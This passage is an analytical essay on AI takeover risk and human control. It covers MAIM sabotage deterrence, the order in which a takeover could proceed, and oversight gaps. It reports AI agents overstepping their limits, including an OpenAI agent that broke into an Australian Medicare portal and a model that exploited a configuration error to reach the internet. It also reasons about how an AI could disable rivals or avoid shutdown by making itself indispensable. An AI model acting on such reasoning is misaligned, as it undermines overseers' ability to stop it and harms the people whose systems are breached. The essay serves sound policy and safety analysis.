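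The same incident also suggests that AI can help defenders, because the AI reviewer that OpenAI tried out afterwards would apparently have been useful had it been in place. This is more hopeful than finding that no defence worked, but only if developers install such reviewers before the next attack. One incident cannot settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and break-ins are easier to count than attacks that never happened because someone used AI to repair a flaw first.

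*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that whether AI favours attackers or defenders varies from tool to tool, and that people can influence the balance through their decisions about research and deployment. A publication from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further, arguing that it makes sense to discuss the balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Evidence about criminals and hospitals is therefore of limited use in judging whether one AI system could disable its closest rival. That depends much more on how well the leading AI companies protect their own computers, and OpenAI's experience in July was not encouraging.

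### The weakest domain

A hostile AI system could use hacking, biological weapons, propaganda, bribery or a method nobody has thought of, and it would presumably choose whichever people were least prepared for. Some critics have made this point against Barnett's argument that no system could easily take over the world. If they are right, we can learn little from the average balance between attack and defence. Suppose there are ten ways to attack and each defence has a 95 per cent chance of holding. If these chances are independent, all ten defences hold only about 60 per cent of the time. The same problem arises within each kind of attack. Hacking, for example, has thousands of possible targets.

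The usual reply is that nobody can take over the world by winning in a single domain. Control of every computer would not by itself give an AI system loyal soldiers, working mines or factories that can replace worn-out chips. If a takeover requires success in three domains and the attacker has an independent 50 per cent chance in each, its chance of succeeding in all three is 12.5 per cent. The defenders would need to hold only one, so they could concentrate on the easiest to protect.

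That reply does not work for an attacker that only wants to destroy, because a single engineered disease might be enough. It is stronger for one that wants to rule, but success in one domain can help the attacker succeed in the next. A system that has broken into the world's banks, for example, can pay people to do things it cannot do itself. If the first success raises its chances in each of the other two domains from 50 to 90 per cent, its chance of succeeding in all three rises from 12.5 to about 40 per cent.

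The order of events also matters. Suppose an AI system needs 3 days to disable its closest rival by hacking and 200 days to gain control of enough industry to survive without people. If the rival is 49 days behind and needs 60 days to prepare a defence, it will be ready after 109 days, which is soon enough to interfere with the attempt to control industry but far too late to stop the hacking. An attacker that disabled its rival first would face no equal for the remaining 197 days.

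An attacker may need to succeed in many domains to take over, but it needs to be fast only in those used to remove the opposition. After that, it would still depend for months on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people control. The people in charge could cut off a data centre's electricity without the help of a superintelligence, but only if they knew that an attack was under way and were willing to act.

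## Whether governments and institutions would stop a leading system

People can stop a dangerous AI system only if they notice what it is doing, are willing to act and have the means to do so. A government could control every power station the system relies on and still learn of an attack a month too late, or it could learn of the attack within the hour and take a month to agree on a response. If it had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the three conditions, and the chances were independent, it would meet all three only about half the time.

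A government can also act before the dangerous system exists, by stopping a rival from building it. At that stage the government has more options, because the system cannot yet defend itself, but much weaker evidence of a threat.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The best-known proposal for doing this came in 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into dominance. The saboteur might secretly corrupt a training run or, if that failed, damage data centres. If every state expects its own bid for dominance to be sabotaged, none has much to gain from making one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

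The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could survive an attack and retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival's project succeeds. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics.

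The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if states can see a bid for dominance in time to disrupt it, share an understanding of what would provoke sabotage, and can do enough damage to matter without starting a full-scale war. The proposal includes measures to help with each condition: inspections of data centres, talks about red lines, a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, and data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a sign of aggression.

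Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so a determined state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should tie the threat to especially risky kinds of research, so that a rival can keep a less dangerous AI programme if it holds back. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of achieving it before its rivals wreck its AI industry. The attempt is then worth 30, so the state should try if holding back would leave it with no AI industry, but not if it could keep an ordinary one worth 40.

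### What rivals could see

Data centres and chip shipments are fairly easy to observe, but a better algorithm is not. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. The essay adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying could also make the race worse, because someone who can measure a rival's progress may be able to steal it.

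A state watching for secret bids for dominance by AI projects could face defeat if it misses one and war if it acts on a false alarm. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is such a bid, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of bids and 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Only about a third of the projects that show the sign would then be real bids. A state that considers defeat five times as bad as the consequences of sabotage should act whenever the chance of a real bid is above 20 per cent. It would therefore act every time it saw the sign, and about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary projects. If inspections cut the share of ordinary projects that raise false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, more than four-fifths of the alarms would be real.

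States would also have to decide what counts as a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is AI research that runs without people. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. One of their critics thinks the interval could be days or weeks. The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts there will be any obvious threshold. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, none of which would justify a war.

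So far, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does with little supervision fit Mazarr's description. They rose over several months, and it is hard to say which percentage should have alarmed a foreign government. Outsiders also know the figures only because the company published them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down a country's power grid. When the forbidden activity is inside a laboratory, a state may be unsure whether it has crossed the line, and its rival may not know that anything has happened.

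### Whether sabotage would be enough

Mazarr also doubts that states could carry out the threat, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think there are easier ways to carry it out. They argue that data centres are hard to put underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat, that most AI companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

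Partial sabotage could be enough. If a country's computing power doubles every year, destroying 80 per cent of it would set the country back by a little over two years, more than enough to cancel a lead of a few months. It would not be enough if the remaining fifth could finish the project, or if the system had already copied itself elsewhere. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

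His greatest worry is that each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, but they blame the race itself. They think frightened states would consider sabotage with or without an official doctrine, and that agreed procedures would make a panicked attack less likely.

Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in research, and make its data centres and the rest of society harder to disrupt. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

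The two approaches differ on how well to protect data centres. Dispersing and fortifying them protects a country from a rival but makes a system that has escaped control harder to shut down. Leaving them exposed keeps shutdown feasible but gives a nervous rival an easy target. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's approach is better, because rivals have less reason to panic and more time to respond in other ways. If self-improvement suddenly accelerates, the vulnerability he wants to remove might be one of the few checks left.

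### A race that could start a war

The same fears could lead to war even if no government adopted MAIM as its policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues this from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care about their survival. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would expect an American superintelligence to make its own nuclear deterrent useless. It might attack before the project was finished, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

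Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The first is that the rival might not realise what was at stake, which they think contradicts the assumptions behind the race. The second is that the project might stay secret, which they think is almost impossible for one so large. The third is that the rival might believe it could win the race itself, which requires a close race that the United States might lose.

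If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a narrow lead is less likely to provoke a war than a wide one, an advantage that comparisons of capability don't show. A rival seven weeks behind can still hope to win, but one hopelessly behind has much less to lose from a war. They give Russia as an example of a country with a weak AI industry that might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' best models.

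Katzke and Futerman also think that governments would prefer joint restraint to victory if they understood the dangers. A state that won the race might provoke a war on the way or lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, including its own. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 to each of two states if both hold back and 2 to each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 12 instead, each would do better to race whatever the other did. Inspections can build trust between states in the first case, but in the second the states would also need a way to punish cheating.

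In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It might stop one government from mistaking another country's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it falls far short of the inspections that Katzke and Futerman have in mind. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also reports doubts about whether the two sides would define an "incident". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, considered an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

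### How often states stop a rising power

The hope that weaker powers will unite against a leader in AI resembles balance-of-power theory, an old theory in international relations that states tend to join forces against any state that becomes too strong. Most earlier tests of this theory used modern Europe. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight cases from other international systems, together spanning more than 2,000 years. It found no general tendency towards balance. Power stayed divided in some cases, and a single state came to dominate in others.

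In ancient China, six states failed to stop a stronger rival. By the third century BCE, the state of Qin was strong enough to frighten the six other major states, which formed several alliances against it. The alliances broke up, partly because Qin made separate deals with their members. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered all six, one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stayed out of the war while Qin conquered the others.

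European states needed several attempts to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. France won its wars against the first five coalitions, between 1792 and 1809, before the sixth and seventh defeated it. Austria lost four of those early wars and still joined the sixth coalition. If a superintelligence permanently disarmed its opponents after its first victory, they could not try again.

The case studies are a good reason not to assume that a coalition would form just because its members would benefit. Each state may hope that others will do the work of resisting, and it may not be clear which power is the most dangerous until it is too late. But we can't use eight cases of states resisting other states to estimate how often governments would unite against an AI system.

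### Why a weaker power might join the stronger side

The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how a threatened state can help the eventual winner. Tlaxcala was an independent state that the Aztec empire had surrounded but not conquered. Its army fought Hernán Cortés when he arrived in 1519, but its leaders then allied with him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed the survivors but sheltered them instead. The following year, fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies besieged and took the city.

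The Tlaxcalans' decision to ally with the Spaniards made sense given what they knew. The Aztecs were a powerful enemy next door, while the Spaniards were few, and nobody in Tlaxcala could tell how many more would come. Spain later gave the Tlaxcalans special privileges, but they lost their independence. A government losing to a foreign rival might likewise accept help from a dangerous AI system because it feared the rival more.

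The analogy has limits, even apart from the role of disease. It is too pessimistic in one respect, because the Spaniards could bring reinforcements from a continent that their opponents could not reach, whereas an AI system runs on computers that people own and can usually find. It is also too optimistic, because the Spaniards had a reason to keep local people alive, whom they needed to grow food and work in the mines, and an AI system with enough robots might have no such reason.

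### How long it took to notice an intrusion

Recent events offer more direct evidence about how people respond to AI systems that do something they shouldn't. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data.

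According to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that the Australian government uses for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

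News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the Australian Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government, and the news took 9 more to reach the Prime Minister's office. The first delay alone may have been longer than the median leading model's lead of seven weeks. Such delays matter because responding early often helps more than responding forcefully, as it did in RAND's simulations of economic rivalry.

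OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might not have been discovered if the company hadn't sent its email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found the breach while reviewing incidents after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records, and Kwon called the intrusion unsophisticated. A more capable system trying to hide would presumably be harder to detect.

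The company has since become faster at reporting hacks. Kwon told the hearing that it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The victim still heard about it from the company responsible. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

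Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, are more encouraging. A human maintainer, the person who decides which changes a software project accepts, rejected malicious code. Such a check can prevent harm, and the maintainer only has to judge the code, without understanding the rest of the attack. However, it is less reliable against repeated attempts. A maintainer who catches 95 per cent of malicious changes will probably stop a single attempt, but if an AI system submits fifty, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Human review has already become a constraint at Anthropic, so companies have a reason to give reviewing to AI.

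### What companies were willing to give up

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model release. One of OpenAI's pauses came in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access. METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

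These pauses are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down without being forced to, but weaker evidence about what it would do if stopping meant losing its lead. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days, which is less than a quarter of a seven-week lead and about a sixteenth of the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner thought a leader might need. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

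An outside authority could make that decision instead, but governments have so far relied mainly on promises. In September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving it legal force.

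The companies later agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

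These measures could make it more likely that somebody notices a problem, but they would do less to ensure that anybody acts on it. Each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published milestones requires a company to stop training or switch off a model if the auditor finds something alarming. A board can order a halt, but its members would have to weigh a danger they are unsure about against the revenue the company would lose, and perhaps its lead.

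### What people still control

A government that decided to stop an AI system today could cut off its electricity and its supply of new chips. Courts can also order a company to shut down a model, and the police can enter the data centre if the company refuses. To survive, the system would need copies on computers that the authorities could not find or reach.

These powers are less precise than they sound, because the same data centre may run both a dangerous system and software that a thousand hospitals use. If officials did not know which computers held copies of the system, they might have to switch off many of them. They would also have no authority over data centres abroad, and a rival government might refuse to help because it wanted the system for itself.

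Legal authority may also fail because the officials with the power to switch a system off might be the ones who benefit most from keeping it on. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to give a state a decisive advantage over other states would also give its controllers enormous power at home. Courts and parliaments could still object, but their orders would matter only if the people in charge of the system, or of the police and the army, obeyed them.

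People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which AI systems gradually replace people in every economic, political and social function. People could still turn the systems off, but doing so would become more and more disruptive.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm and shutting down a system would cause 2. If a shutdown would reliably prevent the catastrophe, a government should act once it thinks the risk is above 2 per cent. Several years later, the same system schedules operations, processes payments and balances the electricity grid, so a shutdown would cause 40 units of harm. The government should now wait until it thinks the risk is above 40 per cent. A system that wanted to avoid a shutdown could therefore protect itself for years just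 by being useful.

Dependence on AI also affects whether people can notice a problem and respond to it. OpenAI is using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents like the Medicare breach, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No human team could read that much, so people have to trust the models. Engineers who have not run a power grid without AI for ten years may be unable to do so in an emergency, even if the manual controls still work.

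Governments and companies can slow this loss of control. A hospital can practise working without its AI systems, a grid operator can keep staff who know how to run the network by hand, and a ministry can avoid relying on a single model. These precautions cost money every year, so companies that skip them can charge lower prices. The precautions are therefore most likely to last where the law requires every competitor to take them.
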